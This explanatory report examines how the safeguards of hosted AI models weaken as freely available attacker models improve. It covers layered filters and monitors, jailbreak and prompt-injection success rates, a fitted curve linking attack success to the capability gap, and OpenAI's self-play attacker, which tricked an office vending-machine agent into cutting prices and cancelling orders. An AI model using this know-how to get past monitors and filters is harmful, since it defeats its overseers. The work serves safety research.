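# How the safeguards of deployed AI models weaken as freely available attacker models improve

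## Deployed models, their safeguards and what it means for a safeguard to decay

Most people who use a large AI model don't have a copy of it. They send text to a company's computers, which run the model and send back an answer. A model used this way is called a hosted model, and the company that runs it is its provider. Two of the largest providers are OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers protect hosted models with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or to stop outsiders from hijacking it. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets harmful help from the model despite its safeguards. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them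 as if they came from its user.

Attackers can use another AI model to write jailbreaks, and the models that anyone can download keep getting better. A frozen safeguard, which is one that its provider leaves unchanged after release, therefore eventually faces stronger attacks than its designers tested it against. Safeguard decay is the resulting loss of protection. Providers can repair some parts of a weakened safeguard within weeks, but they can repair others only with a new model.

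### One request through a hosted service

Suppose a customer asks a hosted model to write ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the Sol, Terra and Luna models, describes in some detail the layers of safeguards the request would face. Anthropic lists much the same layers for its Fable 5 model.

An input filter comes first. A small, fast classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the classifier passes the material to a slower model that OpenAI trained to reason about its safety rules and block anything in a high-risk category. Anthropic runs comparable checks on every request to Fable 5, and often sends blocked requests to a less capable model instead of returning nothing.

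A request that gets through reaches the model itself, which the developer has trained with examples to refuse harmful requests. This trained refusal sometimes fails when it is the only safeguard. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Sol without the hosted service's filters and found that its answers occasionally contained hazardous material, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). Trained refusal can improve considerably from one model to the next. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

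If the model starts to comply, the next safeguard is the output filter. In Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the output to the customer while a separate check decides whether to block it. On a deliberately hard test set, the monitoring system as a whole caught 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

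The remaining layers work more slowly. Automated systems look across conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal, and an account that crosses a risk threshold goes to closer review, sometimes by a person. OpenAI may then block more of the account's requests, remove its access to the most sensitive capabilities, or ban it. OpenAI reasons that a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange has to find every one of them and risks losing the account each time.

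Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, draw it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which one slice covers the holes of another. The protection depends on the layers having different weaknesses. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated. But a disguise that gets past the first filter may well get past the second, and then the pair misses nearly as much as either filter alone. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

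### What the provider can change, and what nobody can

Trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. The weights are fixed in a snapshot, a dated version of the model that customers can call by name, so the provider has to train and release another snapshot to change them. The provider can still adjust nearly everything around the weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained the classifier, and the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

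Developers can also tighten a model's safeguards after deployment. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more innocent coding requests than the old one did. During the same episode, Anthropic took the most drastic measure available and switched the model off for everyone, because US export controls on it took effect on 12 June and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

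The distinction between fixed and adjustable safeguards is not always clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company trained into Astra a refusal boundary that the service can shift for accounts it considers high-risk. The provider can therefore still adjust this safeguard, even though it is in the model's weights.

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls, because it publishes the weights and anyone can download, run and modify them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, points out that basic techniques cheaply remove trained refusals, that a user can disable the accompanying filters, and that the developer cannot patch a weakness in a model it no longer hosts. The developer also cannot recall the model once copies are circulating. Developers have tried "unlearning", which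 is supposed to make a model resist harmful modification, but Bengio and colleagues cite work that reversed it with further training on fewer than 100 examples. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better. For the study of decay, open-weight models matter more as attacker models than as targets, because users can remove their safeguards on the first day and each release gives attackers a tool that they keep.

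### Measuring how well a safeguard holds

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack attempt succeeds within a stated number of tries. Readers tend to skip the number of tries, but the rate means very little without it.

If each attempt to break a model's safeguards has an independent 2% chance of success, the model's ASR is 2% with one try per request. With n tries it is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% at ten tries, 64% at fifty and 87% at a hundred. A second model whose safeguards fail on 10% of attempts is weaker, but a tester who allowed ten tries against the first model and only one against the second would report ASRs of 18% and 10% and rank the two models in the wrong order.

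The one-try ASR also doesn't reliably predict the many-try ASR. Suppose that 90 of 100 requests never succeed, and the other 10 succeed one time in five. The one-try ASR is again 2%, but at a hundred tries it levels off at 10%. Real attackers also adapt after each refusal, which makes things worse for the defender and which the independence assumption ignores.

OpenAI reports its multi-turn jailbreak results by the number of attempts an attacker gets. For n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all n. For indirect prompt injection, OpenAI's headline figure is instead an average per attempt, and Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts. If each attempt independently had the remaining 0.21% chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. For models released up to mid-2025, Bengio and colleagues put the success rate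 of prompt injection within ten attempts at about half.

ASR counts each request separately. A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain, and providers fear it most because an attacker only has to find it once. Testers took the best one that OpenAI's automated search found for GPT-5.6 and ran it on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks and the ordinary model solved 83.6%, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack scored 10.0% in the first internal campaign and 0% after repairs. The 0% applies only to that attack, and the UK AI Security Institute found further universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix those the institute reported, but the institute expects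 more of the same kind to surface.

The third measure, cost to jailbreak, is based on hours of this sort. It is the money or expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak with a stated method. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for two leading systems released six months apart. The first took ten minutes of an expert's time and the second took more than seven hours. Cost to jailbreak depends on the method as much as ASR depends on the number of tries. In the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute could see the filters' decisions in real time, which ordinary attackers cannot, so an outsider would probably need more hours. After thousands of hours of combined testing around Fable 5's launch, Anthropic reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This result gives a lower bound on the cost to jailbreak under those testers' methods, but no upper bound.

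### Decay and three things it is mistaken for

An invented case helps to keep the matter straight. A provider releases a snapshot, Model A, in January. A tester holds a list of 100 harmful requests and lets the best open-weight model of the day make ten tries at each. The ASR is 8%. In September the tester comes back. Nobody has touched Model A's weights, its filters or its account rules. January's attacker still scores 8%, but the best open-weight model of September scores 30%. The difference of 22 points is safeguard decay. (How big a rise to expect depends on the capability gap, roughly how far the attacker outscores the target on benchmarks.)

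Suppose instead that the provider replaces Model A with Model B in June, and January's attacker scores 15% against it. Customers are less well protected, but the attacker is the same, so the change comes from Model B's weaker safeguards. This happens on a small scale. When OpenAI tested trained refusal on severe biology requests, GPT-5.5 responded safely 95.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.3%, which the company called a slight regression.

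Suppose instead that the provider keeps the name Model A but loosens the output filter in May without announcing it. The attacker from January now scores 15% against a service that looks the same from outside. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users get and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Even disclosed changes can mislead a tester who identifies a model only by its name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the identifier deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In August 2026, OpenAI was serving a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while its coding product, Codex, still ran the July version under the same name.

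This second confusion, mistaking a change in the target model for a stronger attacker, is the most awkward one for the evidence. None of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering a call is the one in the safety report. An outside tester who finds a higher attack success rate in September than in January should therefore rerun January's attacker as a control. If the old attacker also succeeds more often than it did in January, the target has changed. Conversely, if a provider tightens a filter without announcing it, the change will hide decay that would otherwise have shown.

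The last thing that can be mistaken for decay is the spread of a known jailbreak among people. In January one person finds a jailbreak for Model A, and by March it is on a public forum and thousands are using it. Misuse rises steeply, but the jailbreak works exactly as well as it did on the first day, and the tester's 8% still holds. Public knowledge of this kind contributed a lot to the ten-minute result above, because the institute's expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks scores "discoverability" separately from what the jailbreak unlocks, which seems right. In practice, though, if the next open-weight model has learned the forum's jailbreak from its training text, it will look like a more skilful attacker, and the tester will have trouble telling how much of its gain comes from skill rather than memory.

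### The vocabulary of software security, and the provider's decisions

Software engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades and have terms for it. A flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, an exploit is a working method of using it, and a patch is the change that removes it. Time-to-exploit is the time from the flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack comes first. The patch gap is the time during which a fix exists, or could be inferred, but exposed systems do not yet run it. Publishing a patch can help attackers, who sometimes work back from it to the flaw, as Anthropic notes in explaining why Fable 5 blocks the automatic writing of exploits. In this analogy, a jailbreak is an exploit and a retrained classifier is a patch. Unlike a software vendor, the provider of a hosted model can patch the service for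 every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install anything. But a retrained classifier blocks a technique and may leave similar ones working, whereas a software patch usually removes the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks.

A provider has to decide when to patch, re-test and retire a deployed model. Patching quickly shortens the time in which a jailbreak is usable, but a rushed classifier blocks honest customers' requests, as Fable 5's did. Re-testing lets a provider find decay before an attacker demonstrates it, since an unchanged safeguard can weaken unnoticed when a better attacker model comes out. The provider could re-test on a fixed schedule or whenever a strong open-weight model is released. Retirement disrupts customers who have built on the model, and it ends the exposure only once every company that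 hosts the model has withdrawn it too.

The case for retirement also depends on how much a jailbreak of the old model would still help an attacker. Anthropic illustrates its severity scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw would have rated as serious in December 2021 but would rate zero today, because every scanner detects it. Similarly, an old model with a decayed safeguard may offer an attacker nothing that a free model does not, in which case withdrawing it protects very few people.

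## How attack success depends on the gap between attacker and target

When a better attacker model comes out, the protection that an unchanged safeguard loses depends on how steeply attack success rises with the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models of widely different strength tried to jailbreak one another. (Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it.) The paper fits a curve relating the attack success rate (ASR) to the capability gap between attacker and target. This curve is the closest the field has to a formula for how safeguards weaken, though it has some large exceptions and leaves out much that matters to a provider.

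### Over 600 pairs of models

Panfilov's team tested 22 open-weight models as attackers against 29 targets, which made over 600 pairs. The team first removed the attackers' trained refusals, because a model that refuses to write jailbreaks looks like a poor attacker even if it is capable. Against each target, an attacker had up to 25 tries at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests that researchers use to compare attacks. The team used four types of attack, all of which imitate how a human tester works on a model through conversation.

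The team deliberately had the attacker models imitate humans, because people have done much of the work of finding jailbreaks and don't become more capable with each model release. Targets may eventually become more capable than their human testers, and the team wanted to know what happens then. Weak attacker models can stand in for those testers, and strong ones for the attackers that old targets will face.

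The team measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with questions from law, physics, psychology and other university subjects. More capable models were better attackers, but attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's success correlated in particular with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro.

Panfilov connects the last trend with persuasion, and argues that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are, since those abilities make them better attackers. The suggestion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two trends. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in chemistry too, so it is hard to separate one subject's contribution from another's with only 22 attackers. Answering multiple-choice questions about social science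 is also a different skill from persuading a model to do something.

With only 50 requests per pair, a true attack success rate of 31% could easily be measured as anything from about 18% to 44% by chance. The trends are more trustworthy than the individual results because they draw on hundreds of pairs.

### The curve

The capability gap uses log-odds in place of raw scores. A model that scores 0.80 gets four questions right for each one it gets wrong, so its odds are 4. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds:

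logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The gap is then

gap = logit(attacker score) − logit(target score)

which is zero when the two models score the same and negative when the attacker is the weaker one. The fitted line puts the ASR on the log-odds scale as well:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The slope k determines how much attack success rises as the attacker improves. The intercept b determines how often an attacker succeeds against a target of equal ability. Both can differ between targets, and their medians are k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

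Converting to log-odds prevents the fitted line from predicting an ASR below 0% or above 100%, as a straight line through raw percentages eventually would. It also gives more weight to points gained near the top of a benchmark, which usually represent more progress than points gained in the middle. Going from 0.80 to 0.85 adds 0.35 to a model's log-odds, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75.

Take a target that scores 0.80 and an attacker that scores 0.75. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 1.10, so the gap is −0.29. Multiplying by 1.73 gives −0.50, and adding the intercept gives −1.29. Converted back from log-odds, that is an ASR of about 22%. The same steps for other attackers against this target give:

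| Attacker's score | Attacker's log-odds | Gap | Predicted ASR within 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.90 | 9% |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | −0.29 | 22% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.35 | 45% |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 65% |

The line can also be written in terms of odds. The odds of a successful attack equal 0.45 × r^1.73, where r is the ratio of the attacker's odds to the target's. If r doubles, the odds of success rise 3.3-fold.

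The ASR changes smoothly as the attacker goes from weaker than the target to stronger. It falls quickly as the attacker drops behind, consistent with the second trend, but an attacker somewhat weaker than its target still succeeds on a fifth of requests. The curve is steepest where the ASR passes 50%, when the attacker is slightly stronger than the target. For the target in the table, the attacker reaches that point at a score of about 0.86.

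Because of the curve's shape, an increase of 0.1 in the attacker's log-odds adds about 1.4 points to an ASR of 9%, but about 4.3 points to an ASR of 45%. A safeguard that has weakened little in its first few months may therefore weaken faster later, even if attackers improve at a constant rate. The ASR of Model A, the invented snapshot, rose from 8% in January to 30% in September. If Model A scores 0.80, then on the median curve the best free attacker's score must have risen from about 0.61 to about 0.79 over that period. This estimate ignores the fact that Model A's tester allowed ten tries and Panfilov's team allowed 25.

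The predicted ASR depends only on the difference between the attacker's log-odds and the target's. If a provider replaces its model with one whose log-odds have risen as much as the attackers' have, the predicted ASR stays the same. If the target is frozen, the predicted ASR rises as attackers improve.

### Where the curve fits badly

Early models in Meta's Llama series resisted attack far better than the curve predicts. It predicts a high ASR for old targets like these because their benchmark scores are well below those of modern attackers. For example, the median line gives an ASR of 86% for a target scoring 0.40 and an attacker scoring 0.75.

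Heavy refusal training probably explains the exception. In the formula, such a target has a much lower intercept than the median. If a target scoring 0.80 had an intercept of −2.79, two below the median, an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 6% of requests instead of 31%, and the ASR wouldn't reach 31% until attackers scored about 0.93. The early Llama models are the study's best evidence that a frozen safeguard can hold up for a long time against attackers much more capable than the model it protects. However, a model that refuses very readily may also reject harmless requests, as Fable 5's tightened filter did.

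MMLU-Pro is also a rough proxy for attacking skill, and it has become rougher as the leading models approach its ceiling, where the log-odds scale magnifies errors. If an attacker and a target both score 0.62 but the attacker's score should be 0.60, the correction changes the predicted ASR by about 3 points. If both score 0.90 but the attacker's score should be 0.88, the correction changes it by about 7 points.

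Faulty questions make this worse. Suppose 8% of a benchmark's questions have wrong answer keys, and two models answer 96% and 99% of the sound ones correctly. Their reported scores will be about 0.88 and 0.91, which gives a gap of 0.30. On the sound questions alone, the gap is 1.42. The curve predicts that the better model will succeed on 43% of requests when attacking the weaker one if the smaller gap is used, and on 84% if the larger one is used. It is hard to say which prediction is nearer the truth, since the team estimated k from reported scores, but for today's strongest models the formula clearly depends on scores that no longer measure much. A harder benchmark would help, though it would need new estimates of k and b.

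A more basic limitation is that the study compares different models in one period rather than following the same target over time. Panfilov posted the first version in May 2025 and revised it in February 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Using the curve as a forecast assumes that an attacker scoring 0.85 next year will perform like one scoring 0.85 in the study, but it may well be better. A newer model's training text contains more published jailbreaks, and its developer may have trained it to work through long tasks with tools, which helps more with attacks than with multiple-choice tests.

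The experiment also lets the attacker make 25 tries without penalty. On a hosted service, monitoring and account bans would lower the number of useful tries, and the published values of k and b apply only to attacks with 25 tries.

### An attacker trained for the job

The attackers in Panfilov's study were general-purpose models with their refusals removed and no special training in attacking. OpenAI has since trained a model to attack on a very large scale. The results from this model, GPT-Red, which OpenAI made public in July 2026, show how much better a model can be at attacking than its general ability would suggest.

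*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did the training. It started from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders train against each other. In each round, the attacker gets a goal, such as extracting private data, and one place where it can insert text or an image into material that a defender will read. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the final version works, and the defender earns one if it resists and still completes its user's task. The attacker earns nothing if automated checks find that the attack broke the rules, for example by altering material that a real outsider couldn't reach. As the defenders learn to resist one approach, the attacker has to find others.

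Several defenders were necessary because an attacker trained against only one tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. The run took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of a recent GPT-5 production model. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run. The run also included ordinary training tasks so that the model would keep its general abilities.

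GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 share the same starting weights and should have similar general ability, so most of the difference in their results should come from GPT-Red's practice at attacking. Wallace and colleagues gave both models ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, with the same tools and three runs each. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks that worked. A formula based on MMLU-Pro would have predicted nearly the same result for both.

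GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, through GPT-5.5. OpenAI also replayed a set of attacks from the training run against GPT models that weren't used in that run, including earlier models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on the earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Training against recent models therefore doesn't seem to make an attacker less effective against older ones. Similarly, when the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker from different stages of a self-play run against saved versions of the defender, later attackers were almost always better against all of the defenders, old and new.

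To compare models with human attackers, OpenAI took scenarios from a public prompt injection competition held in late 2025, replaced the competitors' text with text written by a model, and tested it on GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red did better still and substantially outperformed the humans. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than humans at everything, because a person may think of a new scenario or a new class of attack. The competition scenarios fixed the attacker's goal and the placement of the text in advance, so they tested only part of a human attacker's job.

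GPT-Red also attacked a deployed system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine business in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its assigned goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, getting the agent to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order.

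The curve can translate specialised skill into an equivalent gain in general ability. Suppose attack training doubles an attacker's odds of success against a given target. On the median line, this equals the effect of adding 0.40 to the log-odds of the attacker's score, so a trained attacker scoring 0.80 would perform like an untrained one scoring about 0.86. The doubling is an assumption, since OpenAI's experiments measured prompt injection and Panfilov's measured jailbreaks. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, so its advantage there may be smaller.

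Few attackers could pay for a training run of this size, and OpenAI hasn't released GPT-Red's weights. But an attacker can get part of the gain without that training, by letting a model learn from its failures. In an earlier experiment, OpenAI gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to a GPT-5-series target. The attacker succeeded more often when it could revise its attack after each reply than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Anyone can set up an open-weight model to work this way. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth) likewise found that attack success rises smoothly with the computing power an attacker uses, including against models trained to resist attacks by being exposed to them.

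A provider that estimates its exposure from the capability gap should treat the result as a low estimate for a determined attacker. The best free model's benchmark score indicates what someone can do with the unmodified model, and training it for attacks or using a larger budget would let them do more.

### Why more capable targets aren't reliably harder to break

If attack success depends on the gap, more capable targets should be harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute found little sign of this pattern. Using attacks that people had devised for a public competition on AI agent security, it compared each model's resistance with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. Differences in GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

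The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into building and testing them. Its other tests fit this explanation. Among very recent systems, basic jailbreaks that anyone can find broke some, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model could also be much harder to break on biological misuse than on other subjects. The model's general capability can't explain that difference, which arose because the developer had added monitoring specifically for biology.

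Greater capability can even make a system easier to attack. The institute gives the example of a weaker model monitoring a stronger one. If the stronger model can follow a conversation that the monitor can't, the monitor is of little use.

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Panfilov's curve shows how attack success changes with the attacker when the target is fixed, whereas the institute kept the attacks the same and compared targets. A fixed target's benchmark score is a constant, so it becomes part of the intercept in the formula. The slope for a single target therefore can't show whether a more capable target would be safer. The claim that it would be depends on different targets having similar intercepts, and the results for the early Llama models had already shown that they don't always.

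A rough calculation shows how weak the pattern can become even if every target follows the formula exactly. Suppose a group of targets score around 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, typically between 0.74 and 0.84, which is a standard deviation of about 0.3 in log-odds. Suppose also that their intercepts vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 because some developers work much harder on safeguards than others, and that this effort is unrelated to capability. With k at 1.73, capability contributes (1.73 × 0.3)², or 0.27, to the variance in the log-odds of success, and effort contributes 1.5², or 2.25. Capability then explains 0.27 / 2.52, or 11%, of the variance, which is close to the institute's figure.

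The range of targets also matters. If the same calculation covers models typically scoring between 0.62 and 0.91, capability explains about half of the variation. Panfilov's team deliberately chose models of very different sizes and abilities, whereas the institute concentrates on leading systems, which are more alike, so the pattern would be easier to see in the team's sample even if nothing else differed.

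The two studies also differed in their attackers, targets and measures of success. The human competitors had no benchmark scores, so nobody can place them on the curve. They attacked agents that could take actions, whereas the HarmBench requests are for harmful content, and a more capable agent may be better at carrying out a planted instruction once it has accepted it. The institute measured the average success rate of a selected set of attacks, while Panfilov counted a request as broken if any of up to 25 tries worked. An average over selected attacks depends on how well they carry over from one model to another. When an early version of OpenAI's GPT-Red trained against nine different defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others. A target may therefore do well on the institute's measure because the selected attacks suit other models, and an attacker that adapts to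 that target might still succeed.

In the competition scenarios described above, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward, to under 4% against GPT-5.6. But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and the models before it on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. The models became more capable and received better safety training at the same time, so these results can't be used to separate the two effects. Howe and colleagues found that, in all the models they studied, attackers gained more from extra computing power than defenders gained from training against attacks, but they think larger models with such training might eventually give the defence the advantage.

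Effort explains why one model starts out far better protected than another, but it matters less for decay because it ends when the provider freezes the safeguard. After that, the intercept stays fixed while the attackers' log-odds of success keep rising. The institute's finding still means that a provider can't assume a new model is safer than the old one because it is more capable, or read a particular model's ASR off the median curve.

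A provider could instead estimate the curve for its own model by testing it at release with attackers of different strength. Suppose the model scores 0.80, and attackers scoring 0.62 and 0.75 succeed on 4% and 10% of requests. These results give a slope of 1.61 and an intercept of −1.73, and a predicted ASR of 24% for an attacker scoring 0.85. With only 50 requests, however, the 4% comes from two successes. One success would have raised the prediction to 39%, and three would have lowered it to 17%. A useful forecast needs several hundred requests and more than two attackers, at least one of which should have had some training in how to attack.

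## How fast freely available attackers improve and how cheap they are

A provider that knows the curve for its own model can predict how well an attacker with a given score will do. To predict when such an attacker will be freely available, it also needs to know how fast the best free models improve. Researchers usually report this as a lag, the number of months by which open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights are not released. Recent estimates range from three to eight months.

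### The lag behind closed models

For its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted the months it took open models to match the scores of leading closed models. The lag was four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of maths, coding, reasoning and languages. It was at most eight months on a measure from the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of tasks a model can complete half the time. AISI suspects the lags differ because developers behind the frontier tune their models for popular benchmarks, or because open models struggle more with long tasks. The method can also make open models look closer than they are, because it leaves out closed models that no open model has matched yet.

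Other estimates take an open model and measure how much earlier a closed model first scored as well. For GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, this gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts it at 3.4 months on the Artificial Analysis index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts it at four months on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, but nearly seven months on simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. Getting through one of these networks takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

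DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag varies in the same way. AISI found it five months behind on the short tasks, but on the 32-step network it did worse than a closed model seven months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put it eight months behind on an aggregate measure. Much of the disagreement between published lags therefore comes from the choice of test. Writing a jailbreak within 25 tries is a fairly short task, so the shorter lags probably apply better to it. The longer lags matter more for an attacker that has to work for hours without help.

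It is hard to tell whether open models' lag behind closed models is shrinking. On cybersecurity, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the newer figure of four to seven months is an improvement. But the closed models that open models caught up with date from February 2026 or earlier, before two closed models made unusually large gains in April, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will match those gains as quickly. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that by October 2026 the newer GLM-5.3 led the open models on a cybersecurity index and was six to seven months behind closed models. On general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025 and later raised this to four months for the period since January 2026.

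The general estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points, but Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take about seven months. The two figures differ partly because closed models improve in large steps. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. A smooth trend would have reached 151.6 before Gemini's release, so counting from the release date gives a shorter lag.

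All these lags apply to targets at the frontier. Many customers use smaller hosted models, which may have almost no lead over freely available ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini in March 2026 with an ECI score of 148.7, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, overtook it within five weeks. Anyone can cheaply remove the trained refusals from such a model and then use nearly all of its ability for attacks.

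### From yearly gains to a rate of decay

When the target is frozen, only the attacker's score changes. If the best free attacker gains g log-odds a year, the capability gap also grows by g a year. Putting this into Panfilov's fitted line gives the ASR after t years:

logit(ASR after t years) = logit(ASR at release) + k × g × t

The odds of a successful attack therefore multiply by e^(k × g) each year and double every ln 2 / (k × g) years. With the median slope (k = 1.73) and an assumed g of 1, the odds grow 5.6-fold a year and double about every 4.8 months.

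The doubling applies to the odds, which is nearly the same as a doubling of the ASR only while the ASR is low. One doubling takes an ASR of 8% to 15%, but it takes an ASR of 50% to 67%. For a frozen model that starts at 8%, other values of g give:

| Attacker's gain per year (g) | Odds multiply each year by | Odds double every | ASR after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 9.6 months | 17% |
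| 0.75 | 3.7 | 6.4 months | 24% |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.8 months | 33% |
| 1.5 | 13 | 3.2 months | 54% |
| 2.5 | 76 | 1.9 months | 87% |

Model A, the invented snapshot whose ASR rose from 8% to 30% in eight months, would need a g of about 1.4.

The real value of g is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) fitted yearly trends to the log-odds of record-setting models on three benchmarks. The log-odds rose by 1.0 a year on both GPQA-Diamond (science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), and by 2.5 a year on competition mathematics. Each trend rests on only five to seven models, and most of the top-scoring models are closed. If free models' lag behind closed ones stayed constant, free attackers would gain at the same rate.

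Open models seem to have improved a little more slowly than the frontier. The best open model's ECI score from Epoch AI rose from 142.2 in late May 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or about 10.5 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. If 14 points correspond to 1.0 log-odds, as the science and software benchmarks suggest, g is about 0.75 for freely available attackers and the odds double every 6.4 months. If the conversion is based on the mathematics benchmark instead, g would be about 1.9 and the odds would double every two and a half months.

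Neither figure comes from MMLU-Pro, the benchmark behind k, so this is a rough estimate. An attacker's gain on MMLU-Pro is probably closer to its gain on science questions than to its gain in competition mathematics, which favours the slower rate. But k may be too low for future attacks, because the stronger of the four attack types that Panfilov's team compared had steeper curves. With a slope of 2.2 instead of 1.73, a g of 0.75 would double the odds every five months.

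If a provider releases a frontier model when the best free attacker is four months behind, and g is 1, the ASR on the median curve is 20% at release, 31% four months later when the attacker catches up, and 59% after a year. With a lag of eight months, the ASR follows the same curve four months later, starting at 13% and reaching 45% after a year.

Stronger refusal training has the same effect in the formula, because it lowers the intercept without changing the slope. Lowering the intercept by 2 delays any given ASR by 2 / (k × g) years, or about 14 months if g is 1. That is a considerable delay for a model that may be in service for only a year or two. This estimate assumes that heavily protected models have the usual slope, but the early Llama models fitted the curve too poorly to confirm that.

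### Decay at model releases

The formula describes smooth growth, but the best free attacker improves only when someone publishes a better model. The open models that raised the ECI record in Epoch AI's scores show how uneven that improvement is. The last column converts each ECI gain to log-odds, at 14 points per unit, and applies the median slope.

| Open-weight model | Release date | ECI score | Odds of success multiply by |
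|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 142.2 | – |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | 1.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.5 |

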